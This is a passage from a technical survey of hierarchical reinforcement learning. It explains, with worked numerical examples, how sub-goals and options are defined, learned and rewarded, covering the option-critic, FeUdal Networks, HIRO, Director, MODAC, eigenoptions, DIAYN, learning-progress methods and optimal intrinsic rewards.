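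Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values of Q. An agent that gets the bonus learns just as it would without the bonus if its Q estimates for each state s started out higher by Φ(s). The bonus for leaving the room therefore acts like an initial guess that being outside is worth 0.5 more, which the agent corrects as it learns. The sub-goal can speed up learning, or slow it down if the guess is bad, but the task reward remains the agent's only lasting measure of success.

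Later work has extended the method, sometimes losing the guarantee. When the potential also depends on the action, as in Φ(s, a), it no longer lowers every action's estimated value by the same amount. The agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it picks an action, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a method for converting other bonuses into potential-based ones changes the best policy in some cases. Behboudian and colleagues discovered this and proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training instead.

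Shaping can also guide the choice of sub-goals. *S3* (2026) gives the high-level policy a potential-based penalty for choosing sub-goals that increase uncertainty in the agent's rough model of its environment. The potential is action-dependent because it depends on the chosen sub-goal as well as the state.

### Sub-goals that take the task reward into account

Sutton, Machado and colleagues keep the separate option but change what it trains on. In their reward-respecting subtasks, the cumulant is the task reward itself, so the option counts everything the agent gains or loses on the way. The stopping value is the estimated task value of the state where the option stops, plus a bonus for achieving the sub-goal:

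E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ⁻¹z(Sₖ)], with z(s) = v(s) + bonus(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the task value of s. Sutton, Machado and colleagues point out that without the bonus, the subtask would be roughly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

To apply this to the two exits, keep the rule that "leave the room" ends at an exit, and suppose the agent's value estimates are correct. The task reward inside the room is 0. The near exit has a value of 0.9⁸, or 0.430, because the treasure is 9 steps away. The far exit has a value of 0.9², or 0.810. With a bonus of 0.5 for reaching either exit, the near exit is worth 0.9 × (0.430 + 0.5), or 0.837, and the far exit is worth 0.729 × (0.810 + 0.5), or 0.955. The option now takes the far exit, as the task requires. The size of the bonus matters, though:

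| Bonus for reaching an exit | Near exit | Far exit | Option takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.387 | 0.590 | Far exit |
| 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.955 | Far exit |
| 2 | 2.187 | 2.048 | Near exit |

With no bonus, the ranking is the same as for the task returns of 0.349 and 0.531, but the values are slightly higher because the formula discounts the stopping value by one fewer step. The preference switches at a bonus of about 1.19. Above that, getting the bonus two steps sooner is worth more than ending up closer to the treasure.

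These numbers assume that the agent already knows the value of each exit, which is the same difficulty Dietterich had with his pseudo-rewards. Sutton, Machado and colleagues use the agent's current estimates, which may be poor early in training. An agent that has never found the treasure might value both exits at 0 and would then take the near one.

To set the bonus, the researchers describe each state by a list of features, such as "is in the hallway", and estimate the state's value as a weighted sum of those features. To make a subtask for one feature, they replace its current weight with one of the highest weights it has had. The bonus is the difference between these two weights. This makes sense only for features whose weights change. For example, a key becomes useful only when someone locks the door. An agent can learn to fetch the key while the door is unlocked, so that the option is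 ready when the door is locked.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid of two rooms connected by a hallway square. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the other. Each step in an area between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1, so the best route went around it. They trained two options to reach the hallway, one on a reward-respecting subtask and the other to take the shortest path. The reward-respecting option went around the penalized area, and the shortest-path option went straight through it.

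The agent then learned models of the options and used them to plan. In all cases it eventually found the best policy. It did so much faster with the reward-respecting option than with primitive actions alone, but more slowly with the shortest-path option. Sutton, Machado and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the slowdown: the planner had five choices to evaluate in each state instead of four, and the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route.

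They also varied the weight that sets the bonus. With a weight of 1, the option went around the costly area. With a weight of 100, it took the shortest path to the hallway, which matches the effect of a large bonus in the two-exit example. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between, and planning was still faster than with the shortest-path option. A weight of 0.1 gave the fastest planning at first but slowed it down later.

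Even the option with a weight of 1 didn't always head for the goal. In the second room, it went directly to the goal from nearby squares, but from squares near the hallway it turned back, because the bonus made the hallway worth more. The planner could avoid this detour by choosing primitive actions instead of the option in those squares.

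## Sub-goals learned from the task reward

In MAXQ, a programmer writes every subtask, and in reward-respecting subtasks, the designer picks a feature and a bonus. Other methods learn more of this from the task reward. Some train options directly on the task return, without sub-goals. Others use the task reward to train a manager that picks targets, and they reward a worker for reaching them. A third approach uses the task return to adjust the sub-goal rewards.

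### The option-critic

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained each option's policy and termination function, along with the high-level policy, on the task return, with no separate reward for any option. The designer chooses the number of options and lets each one start in any state.

The method works by gradients. A gradient measures how much the return would change if a parameter increased slightly, and training moves each parameter in the direction that raises the return. The gradients use three values:

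- Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s while option o is running.
- Q(s, o) is the expected return from running o in s, averaged over the actions its policy might pick.
- V(s) is the expected return from choosing an option afresh in s.

If J is the expected return from the start and θ stands for the parameters of the option policies, the first gradient is

∂J/∂θ = Σ μ(s, o) Σ [∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

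The outer sum is over states and options, the inner sum is over actions, and μ(s, o) is a discounted count of how often the agent is in s with o running. Training therefore makes an action more likely when it is worth more to the whole task than the alternatives. Q(s, o, a) includes the task reward earned after the option ends, but Bacon and colleagues point out that a sub-goal reward ignores the effect on the overall objective. In the room with two exits, this gradient would push the "leave the room" option towards the far exit, which is better for the task.

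The second gradient is for the termination functions. When the agent arrives in a state s′ with option o running, the option either continues or ends, and the value of arriving is

U(s′, o) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

Increasing β shifts weight from Q(s′, o) to V(s′). Whether this helps depends on the advantage of the option, A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), which compares continuing with choosing again. With ψ for the parameters of the termination functions, the gradient is

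∂J/∂ψ = −Σ μ(s′, o) [∂β(s′, o)/∂ψ] A(s′, o)

Here μ counts arrivals in s′ with o still running. Because of the minus sign, a negative advantage raises β and a positive advantage lowers it.

Suppose the agent has just picked up the key, but its current option would wander for two steps before control returned to the high-level policy. Continuing is worth 0.9² × 0.590, or 0.478, and choosing again is worth 0.590, so the option's advantage is −0.112. Raising the termination probability β from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the value of arriving at the key from 0.534 to 0.545, so training makes the option more likely to stop there. Two steps before the key, the same option may have a positive advantage, because a high-level policy that is still learning would sometimes replace it with a worse one, in which case training lowers β there. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) compares this with an older rule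 called interruption, which ends an option whenever Q(s, o) falls below V(s).

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms, with a goal that stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, the agent learned the first task about as fast as two flat agents and recovered faster after the goal moved. Whether the agent had four or eight options, they were most likely to end near doorways, although the researchers had not told the agent that doorways mattered. The researchers also trained agents with eight options on four Atari games, and these agents beat the published results of DQN, an early flat deep-learning agent, on three of the games.

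The option-critic trains every option on the same return as the whole agent, and no part of the agent gets a reward for reaching a doorway. It learns where to end options without learning a separate standard of success, although the doorways look like sub-goals on a map of where the options end.

### Why these options collapse

Options trained this way often stop being useful as options. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common outcomes. Either one option solves the whole task, or the high-level policy changes options at every step. In the building with the treasure, both outcomes earn as much as a sensible division into three stages:

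| How the agent divides the ten steps | High-level choices | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Three options: key, door, treasure | 3 | 0.387 |
| One option for the whole route | 1 | 0.387 |
| A new option at every step | 10 | 0.387 |

Maximising the task reward does not require options to last, or the agent to keep several of them. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained to optimise returns tend to disappear in the long run, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally.

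The termination gradient also has a bias towards stopping. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o), so no option can have an advantage above zero. The best option's advantage is zero, so the gradient doesn't change its β, but the other options have negative advantages and learn to end sooner. Because the agent's estimates are noisy, the best option will sometimes look slightly worse than another, and each such error raises its β, with nothing to lower it again.

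Bacon and colleagues saw options shrink over time and countered this by adding 0.01 to every advantage in the termination gradient. With this margin, the best option has an advantage of 0.01, so it learns to continue. The option that would wander after picking up the key has an advantage of −0.102, so it still learns to stop. The margin acts as a small penalty for stopping to choose again, and it comes from the designer rather than the task.

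A single option can take over for a different reason, which is that each option has a policy for every state and so can learn the whole task. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes both kinds of collapse to uneven training, in which the agent settles early on whatever first brings reward. An option that happens to do well at the start is then chosen more often and gets more practice. The paper still lists collapse as a main obstacle, which suggests that the fixes of 2016 and 2017 did not solve the problem.

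### Managers that learn which targets to set

Rewarding the lower level for reaching targets avoids part of this problem, because the lower level then has something to learn other than the task. The manager still has to learn which targets are worth setting, and three systems teach it in different ways.

FeUdal Networks, the system of Vezhnevets and colleagues, takes its name from the feudal design of Dayan and Hinton. The manager's sub-goal is a direction in a learned description of the state, with a horizon of ten steps. The manager learns by comparing its direction g with the way the agent actually moved:

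∇g = A × ∇cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, g)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A is the amount by which the return exceeded the manager's estimate. In a simplified two-dimensional version, suppose the manager's direction was northeast and the agent went due east, which gives a cosine of 0.71. The update turns the manager's direction towards east if the return was better than expected, and away from east if it was worse.

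The worker trains on the task reward plus a weighted bonus for moving in directions the manager recently set. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train the manager through the worker's gradients, as one large network, because the sub-goals would then be internal variables with no particular meaning. A version they did train that way performed significantly worse. Another version, in which the worker trained only on the bonus, did better than the other variants they tried but not as well as the full system.

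Their main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward comes from picking up a key. The hierarchical agent solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with about as many parameters needed more than 300 million steps to solve the room, and then made no progress until about 900 million. Two of the learned sub-goals, at a ladder and the key, were in roughly the same places as sub-goals Kulkarni and colleagues had marked by hand. The comparison with the flat agent doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the manager also used a higher discount factor (0.999 against 0.99) and the hierarchical agent trained on longer stretches of play. On *Alien*, *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, a flat agent scored higher.

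Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learned description of the state. In their system, HIRO, a sub-goal is a desired change in the raw measurements of a simulated four-legged robot's position and joints. The worker's reward is minus the distance to the target:

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If the robot is at position 2 and the sub-goal is +3, the target is position 5. After a step to position 3, the reward is −2 and the remaining sub-goal becomes +2, which keeps the target at position 5. The robot gets this reward from the first step, before it has reached any target or earned any task reward. The manager trains on the sum of task rewards between one sub-goal and the next.

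When both levels train at once, the manager's old experience becomes misleading. Suppose the manager once set a sub-goal of +3 and the early worker reached only +1. A better worker would now cover the full distance, so the old record no longer shows what a sub-goal of +3 leads to. HIRO compares ten candidate sub-goals and replaces the old one with the one that would make the present worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions, perhaps +1. The manager can then learn from sub-goals it never set. Without this correction, the system still did quite well on easier tasks but much worse on the two hardest.

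In one of those two tasks, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. A robot that walks straight pushes the block into its own path, so it has to go around and push the block aside. In the other, the robot has to push a block into a gap to make a bridge. After 10 million steps, HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at the first task, 66% at the second, and 99% at a U-shaped maze. A variant that used a learned description of the state, as FeUdal Networks does, scored 0% on all three. A flat agent made almost no progress. The researchers also tried several versions of the option-critic, but none performed reasonably well. They suggest that the option-critic's options had trouble learning to walk from the task reward alone.

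HIRO's designers helped the robot by including its position in its measurements and by making the task reward grow as it approached the target. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) removed both aids in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Their system, Director, receives images from the robot's own camera, readings from its body, and a reward only while the robot touches a target object. It learns a world model, a network that compresses what the robot senses into 1,024 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change.

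A manager would struggle to choose all 1,024 numbers in a target state directly, so Director learns a shorter code for them. Each code consists of eight choices with eight alternatives each, which gives about 16.8 million possible codes. Every eight steps the manager picks a code, a decoder turns it into a full target state, and the worker is rewarded for making its state similar to the target. The worker gets no task reward. Hafner and colleagues argue that giving the task reward to the lower level, as FeUdal Networks does, leaves it unclear what the upper level contributes. Director's manager trains on the task reward plus a novelty bonus with a tenth of the weight.

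Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes, and it solved all of them. A flat agent using a similar world model solved only the smallest, and a flat agent with its own exploration bonus solved none reliably. Because the decoder can turn targets into images, the researchers could see which targets the manager had chosen. In one maze, the manager first set a purple wall as the target, then the object that gives the reward. It had learned to set a brown wall behind the object as the next target, which made the robot step onto the object.

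### Learning the sub-goal reward itself

In FeUdal Networks, HIRO and Director, the designers wrote the rule for scoring the worker, and the manager only supplies the target. In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) use the task return to shape the rule as well. Each option in their system, MODAC, has one neural network that computes its sub-goal reward and another that determines when the option ends.

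Training alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, each option improves its policy using its current sub-goal reward, and the manager improves its choices using the task reward. In the outer loop, the improved agent collects new experience, possibly on another task, and the system measures the task return. It then works out how a different sub-goal reward would have changed the option's policy, and how that policy would have changed the return. If η is a parameter of the sub-goal reward and θ′ is the option's policy after the inner loop, then

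∂J/∂η = (∂J/∂θ′) × (∂θ′/∂η)

Suppose that one more unit of reward for entering the upper-left room makes the option 2 percentage points more likely to go there after its next update. If each percentage point adds 0.003 to the task return, the extra unit adds about 0.006, and the outer loop increases the reward for entering the room. On tasks where going there wastes time, the effect is negative and the outer loop reduces that reward. Sub-goal rewards therefore last only if they help across many tasks.

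Veeriah and colleagues tried this in a gridworld of four connected rooms, with training goals scattered through three of them and four options to learn. Three of the options each learned to lead to a different room with goals, and the fourth duplicated parts of the others. The agent wasn't told about rooms, but the options reflected the researchers' choice of where goals could be. The researchers then froze the options and gave them to an untrained manager. In the gridworld and in a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks, it learned unseen tasks faster with these options than with options from two earlier methods, one of them a version of the option-critic.

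MODAC has the same weakness as the option-critic, because its manager can also use primitive actions and could solve every task without options. The researchers therefore penalized the manager during training each time an option ended. They removed this penalty when testing on new tasks.

| System | Fixed by the designers | Learned | Trains the high level | Trains the low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
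| Option-critic | Number of options, margin for stopping | Option policies, when to stop | Task reward | Task reward |
| FeUdal Networks | Sub-goals as directions, ten-step horizon | Description of the state, which direction to set | Task reward | Task reward and a bonus for following the direction |
| HIRO | Sub-goals as changes in position and joints | Which change to set | Task reward | Distance to the target |
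| Director | New target every eight steps | Code for targets, which target to set | Task reward and a novelty bonus | Similarity to the target |
| MODAC | Number of options, switching cost, training tasks | Sub-goal rewards, when to stop | Task reward minus the switching cost | Learned sub-goal reward |

None of these systems gets its stages from the task reward alone, because the designers also supplied a fixed interval, a margin, a penalty or a reward for reaching targets. Within those limits, the task reward determines a great deal, including what counts as success for an option in MODAC. Some recent work still relies on hand-made stages. In *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025) specify the regions that their options move between and leave automatic discovery to future work. They report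 large gains over standard methods in grid environments.

### Do the sub-goals do the work?

A hierarchical agent may beat a flat one for reasons other than its sub-goals. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated the possible causes on four tasks with the simulated robot: the U-shaped maze, the task with a block in the way, and two in which it had to push a small block to a target. Flat agents had made almost no progress on any of them. Hierarchy might help training, because values spread faster over longer steps and because "go two metres left" is easier to evaluate than a set of forces on joints. It might also help exploration, because the robot keeps going in one direction for longer and tries out places instead of random movements.

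The researchers first varied how long each high-level choice lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. The standard HIRO agent used ten steps for both. Any length above one worked about equally well in training. Longer choices while collecting experience tended to help on three of the tasks, but even an agent that chose a new sub-goal at every step made some progress, so the length of the choices explained only part of the gap.

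They then trained a flat agent alongside HIRO that chose joint forces directly and had no sub-goals. This "shadow" agent drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. With value updates that counted three steps of reward at a time, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. A flat agent that used multi-step updates without HIRO's experience made almost no progress because it lacked good data.

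In the last experiment, two sets of flat agents had to find good data without HIRO:

- In Explore & Exploit, one policy trained on the task reward and another trained to reach randomly generated positions. At regular intervals the system picked one of them to control the robot, the task policy with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.
- In Switching Ensemble, five policies all trained on the task reward, and the system picked one at random at regular intervals. None of them had sub-goals.

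Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the task that combined pushing a block with a maze, and Switching Ensemble on the one with a block in the way. Both methods usually did better when a policy kept control for several steps instead of one. The researchers concluded that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, which agrees with what Jong and colleagues found for options in small grids.

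The Explore & Exploit result is the most informative about sub-goals. Its target positions were random, with no manager to learn which ones served the task, and it still matched HIRO on three tasks. On those tasks, trying to reach places was useful, but which places apparently mattered little. The shadow agent also shows that a policy can learn the finished behaviour without any sub-goals, given the right experience. If a robot goes around a block and pushes it aside, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a sub-goal of getting behind the block.

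HIRO's sub-goals still affect what it does. Its worker trains to reach whatever target it receives, so a different target produces different movements, even if some other agent could do the task without one. The study also covered a narrow range of cases. Every high-level choice lasted a fixed number of steps, the sub-goals were positions on the floor, and the researchers did not test whether skills carry over to new tasks, which is where MODAC's options were useful. Director's results also suggest that some kinds of exploration are not enough, since a flat agent with an exploration bonus failed in its larger mazes. But that agent often flipped the robot over with erratic movements, which keeping to one policy for several steps might have prevented. Hafner and colleagues' comparison therefore leaves open whether a flat agent with steadier exploration could have solved the mazes.

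### Options in language models

Language models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning step by step, which takes time and computation. In recent work, Li and colleagues propose replacing the written steps with options, each a learned vector inside the model. They add a reward for variety to the usual objective so that the model doesn't use one option almost all the time.

The model first learns the options from written examples of human reasoning, and reinforcement learning on the task reward can then refine them. A step learned from those examples is closer to one of Dietterich's subtasks than to one of HIRO's targets, because people had already worked out how to divide the task.

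Li and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed strong baselines on simulated locomotion. On logical reasoning, they claim only that its results were competitive. Competitive results are consistent with a flat model doing just as well, so they are not evidence that learned options make language models better at reasoning. Matching written reasoning with less computation would still be useful.

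*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on the option-critic for neural networks in which only a few parts, called experts, process each input. It keeps the rule that an option should run longer when continuing is worth more than switching. An option in such a network could be a choice of which experts to use, rather than a way to bring about an outcome in the world.

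## Sub-goals set by other standards

A method that learns sub-goals from the task reward can learn little until the agent finds some reward. Other methods pick sub-goals by a standard that the agent can apply much earlier, such as the layout of its environment or how fast it is improving at something. The task reward may still train the high-level policy, but it does not determine what counts as a sub-goal. In nearly all of these systems, the designer supplies the standard.

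### The layout of the environment

The option-critic's options tended to end near doorways. An agent can also look for doorways directly, by searching for bottlenecks, which are states that many routes have to pass through. One way to do this treats the states as points in a network and links two states if a single action leads from one to the other. Each state v then gets the score

b(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

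Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between states s and t, σ(s, t | v) is the number that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other states. If a doorway one square wide joins two rooms of nine squares each, the 18 squares in the rooms form 153 pairs. Of these, 81 have one square in each room, so the doorway scores 81. The squares on either side of the doorway score slightly more, and a corner far from it scores about 1.3. The agent then learns options for reaching high-scoring states.

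Picking up the key is a bottleneck too. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so every route from states without it to states with it goes through the pickup. An agent that has explored both before and after the pickup can find this bottleneck without having seen the treasure. But a doorway into an empty room scores as high as a doorway into a treasure room of the same size. Jong and colleagues' agents learned more slowly when they had doorway options from the start and the goal was somewhere else.

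Spectral methods use the same network to produce a whole family of options. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, called them eigenoptions. The method starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A records which states have a link between them and D records how many links each state has. An eigenvector e of this matrix satisfies Le = λe and gives every state a number. When λ is small, the numbers change gradually from one state to the next. The option's reward for moving from s to s′ is

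r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

For a corridor of five squares, the two eigenvectors with the smallest λ above zero are, up to scale:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| λ = 1.38 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The first row rewards walking to square 1. Reversing its signs gives an option for walking to square 5, and reversing the second row's signs gives one for walking to the middle. So the first eigenoptions tend to cross the whole space and don't particularly favour doorways. Machado and colleagues found that an agent with enough eigenoptions needed fewer steps on average to get between two states, even when it acted at random. The designer fixes the formula and the description of the states. If the description left out the key, neither method could find it.

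### Behaviours an observer can tell apart

Another standard looks at the agent's behaviour and asks whether its skills lead to different places. The best-known example is DIAYN, from Eysenbach and colleagues' *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). The agent draws a skill number z at random and acts on it for an episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

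r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or 1.28. If it can only guess, the reward is 0. The skills therefore spread out. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump with no task reward at all.

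The agent gets as much reward for a skill that has it stand in an empty corner as for one that has it fetch the key, as long as no other skill takes it to that corner. The designer influences what the agent learns by choosing the number of skills and what the discriminator can observe. If the discriminator observes only the agent's position, the agent has no incentive to pick anything up.

Empowerment is a related measure of how much an agent can affect its future. For a horizon of n steps it is

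max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the final state gives about the actions that led to it. If each action always has the same effect in a given state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Suppose an agent beside the locked door can reach 8 states in three steps without the key and 16 with it. The key then raises its empowerment from 3 bits to 4, so an agent that seeks states with high empowerment has a reason to fetch the key even if there is no treasure. It would have the same reason to fetch a key to any other room that added as many reachable states. The designer chooses the horizon n and what counts as a different outcome, and both choices can change which states have high empowerment.

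### Practice goals

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake, as children do when they play. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that practises in a similar way. It lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The designers made changes in light and sound "salient". The first time the agent happens to turn on the light, it creates an option for doing so and a model that predicts the result. Each time a salient event e happens, the agent receives an intrinsic reward, computed inside the agent and separate from the task reward:

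r = τ[1 − P(e | s)]

P is the probability that the option's model gave to the event, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, the reward is 1 for an event the model gave zero probability. As the model improves and raises the probability to 0.6 and then to 0.95, the reward falls to 0.4 and then to 0.05, so the agent turns to something else.

This reward trains only the policy that picks what to do next. Each option is judged by a separate standard, whether it brings about its event. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes 14 actions from scratch. With options for the light, the music and the bell, the agent makes far fewer decisions. The simpler events came earlier in training, although nobody had programmed that order.

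Rewarding prediction error can keep an agent practising something it can't learn to predict any better. If a switch worked only half the time, even a perfect model would give the light a probability of 0.5, so the agent would receive a reward of 0.5 each time the light came on, however long it played. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, credits Oudeyer and colleagues with an important insight, to reward improvement in prediction rather than the current error. The faulty switch then soon stops being rewarding because the agent's predictions stop improving.

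Applied to goals, learning progress is the change in how often the agent succeeds. CURIOUS, a system that Colas and colleagues published in 2019, picks a practice goal g from N kinds of goal with probability

P(g) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP(g)| / Σ |LP|

where LP is the recent success rate minus the earlier one, and ε is the share of choices made at random. With ε = 0.2, four practice goals in the building might look like this:

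| Practice goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the key | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Open the door | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Return to the start | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 32% |
| Walk through a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the agent also tends to practise skills that are getting worse. Colas and colleagues found that their agent worked first on the goals it could achieve and went back to ones it was forgetting. In a 2022 survey, Colas and others call agents "autotelic" if they set themselves goals and learn to reach them. In CURIOUS, the designers still chose the kinds of goal, the tests for success and the aim of making progress.

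### How 175 people chose their goals

Some evidence suggests that people use a similar signal. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), 175 undergraduates played an online game in which they learned to brew potions. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions, tried a sequence of ingredients, and saw the flask fill up or stay empty. Players got no other reward for filling the flask.

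Ordinary learning progress stays at zero until the first success, which makes it a poor guide to a puzzle like a combination lock. Someone who has ruled out most of the combinations has made progress, even though every attempt has failed. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress and measure what is left to do:

LLP = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

Latent learning progress (LLP) drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible sequences, so LLP falls to 0.25 after nine different failures, while ordinary learning progress is still 0.

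The researchers modelled each choice with a softmax rule, which gives every potion a score and makes higher scores more likely to win:

P(g) = exp(Σ βᶠVᶠ(g)) / Σ exp(Σ βᶠVᶠ(g′))

The V's are quantities such as the success rate and LLP, each β is the weight a player puts on one of them, and the outer sum in the denominator runs over all the potions. The fitted weights on both the success rate and LLP were negative on average. With weights of −4 and −3, close to the averages, a solved potion scores −4, one with a quarter of its sequences left scores −0.75, and an untouched one scores −3. A player choosing among these three picks the nearly solved potion 87% of the time, the untouched one 9% and the solved one 3%. Many players did behave like this, working through one potion's sequences in order before moving to the next.

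A model with success rate and LLP best explained the choices of about 63% of players. Another 22% fit a version that also included whether one potion's recipe could help with another's, and only 12% fit a model with ordinary learning progress. Players chose the harder four-ingredient potions more often than the two-ingredient ones, although they succeeded less often with them. But eight players mostly repeated a few potions they were already good at.

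The researchers wrote the list of goals, so the experiment shows people selecting goals rather than inventing them. Unlike CURIOUS, the players had no given rule for choosing, so the researchers had to infer the rule, and how it varied from person to person, from the players' choices. The formula for LLP is specific to this game because it requires knowing the number of possible sequences. Molinaro and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that used it.

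### Goals suggested by human text

Learning progress can rank goals, but it doesn't help much if there are millions of possible ones and most are pointless. Language models can narrow them down, because people have written a great deal about what is worth doing with a key. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a written description of the agent's situation and had it suggest goals. A separate program described in words what the agent then did. The reward for a suggested goal g is

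r = cos(E(description), E(g)) if this is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where E turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. With a threshold of 0.9, "picks up the key" might match the goal "get the key" with a similarity of 0.95 and earn 0.95, while "walks left" earns nothing. Du and colleagues tested this in a survival game and a household simulator. Before it had any task to do, the agent covered more of the behaviours that a person would consider sensible, and it usually did at least as well as other agents on tasks the researchers gave it later.

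A language model will probably output getting the key as a sub-goal before the agent has touched it, which no other method in this section could do, but it will probably do so even in a building where the key fits no lock. The standard for choosing sub-goals comes from the people who wrote the model's training text, and the designer picks the model, the prompt and the threshold.

Klissarov and colleagues also cover methods in which such models, instead of suggesting goals, give feedback on behaviour, write the reward as computer code or act as the policy itself. They see a possible benefit in sub-goals that people can read. A person can understand and correct a robot's plan to "reach the stairs", but can do little with a list of forces at its joints.

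### When a different reward serves the designer better

It may seem wasteful to reward an agent for anything except what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, show why it often isn't. They separate the designer's measure, F, which scores an agent's whole lifetime, from the reward r that the agent learns from, and they define the optimal reward as

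r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the lifetime of an agent that learns from r, and the average is over all the environments it might face. The designer's measure is one of the candidates for r, so the best candidate cannot do worse than that measure and may do better.

In their main example, an agent moves around a grid with a closed box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it one step after opening the box. An open box closes again after about ten steps on average. The designer measures success by the amount of food eaten. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, and the best reward function gave −0.05 for most steps on which the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore spent the first 10,000 steps running back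 and forth opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned to open boxes, and it ate more in total than an agent that had the best reward based on food alone and mainly waited beside one box.

The designer values opening boxes only as a means to food, but the agent's own reward function directly rewards opening them. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree, by how directly each is connected to the designer's measure.

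The gain comes from the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and after the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm unless it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked. The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

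R = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took on the previous step adds nothing, and one it last took ten steps ago adds 0.9β₂. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something it hadn't done recently.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
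| Designer's reward (eating only) | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none. It probably found one or two and then kept returning to where it had last eaten, though the next worm never appears there. The bird rewarded mostly for variety kept moving between corridors and ate over 7,000 times as many.

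In another version the bird could see the worm, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The internal reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all. It also made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, because no worm was ever further away than that. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's.

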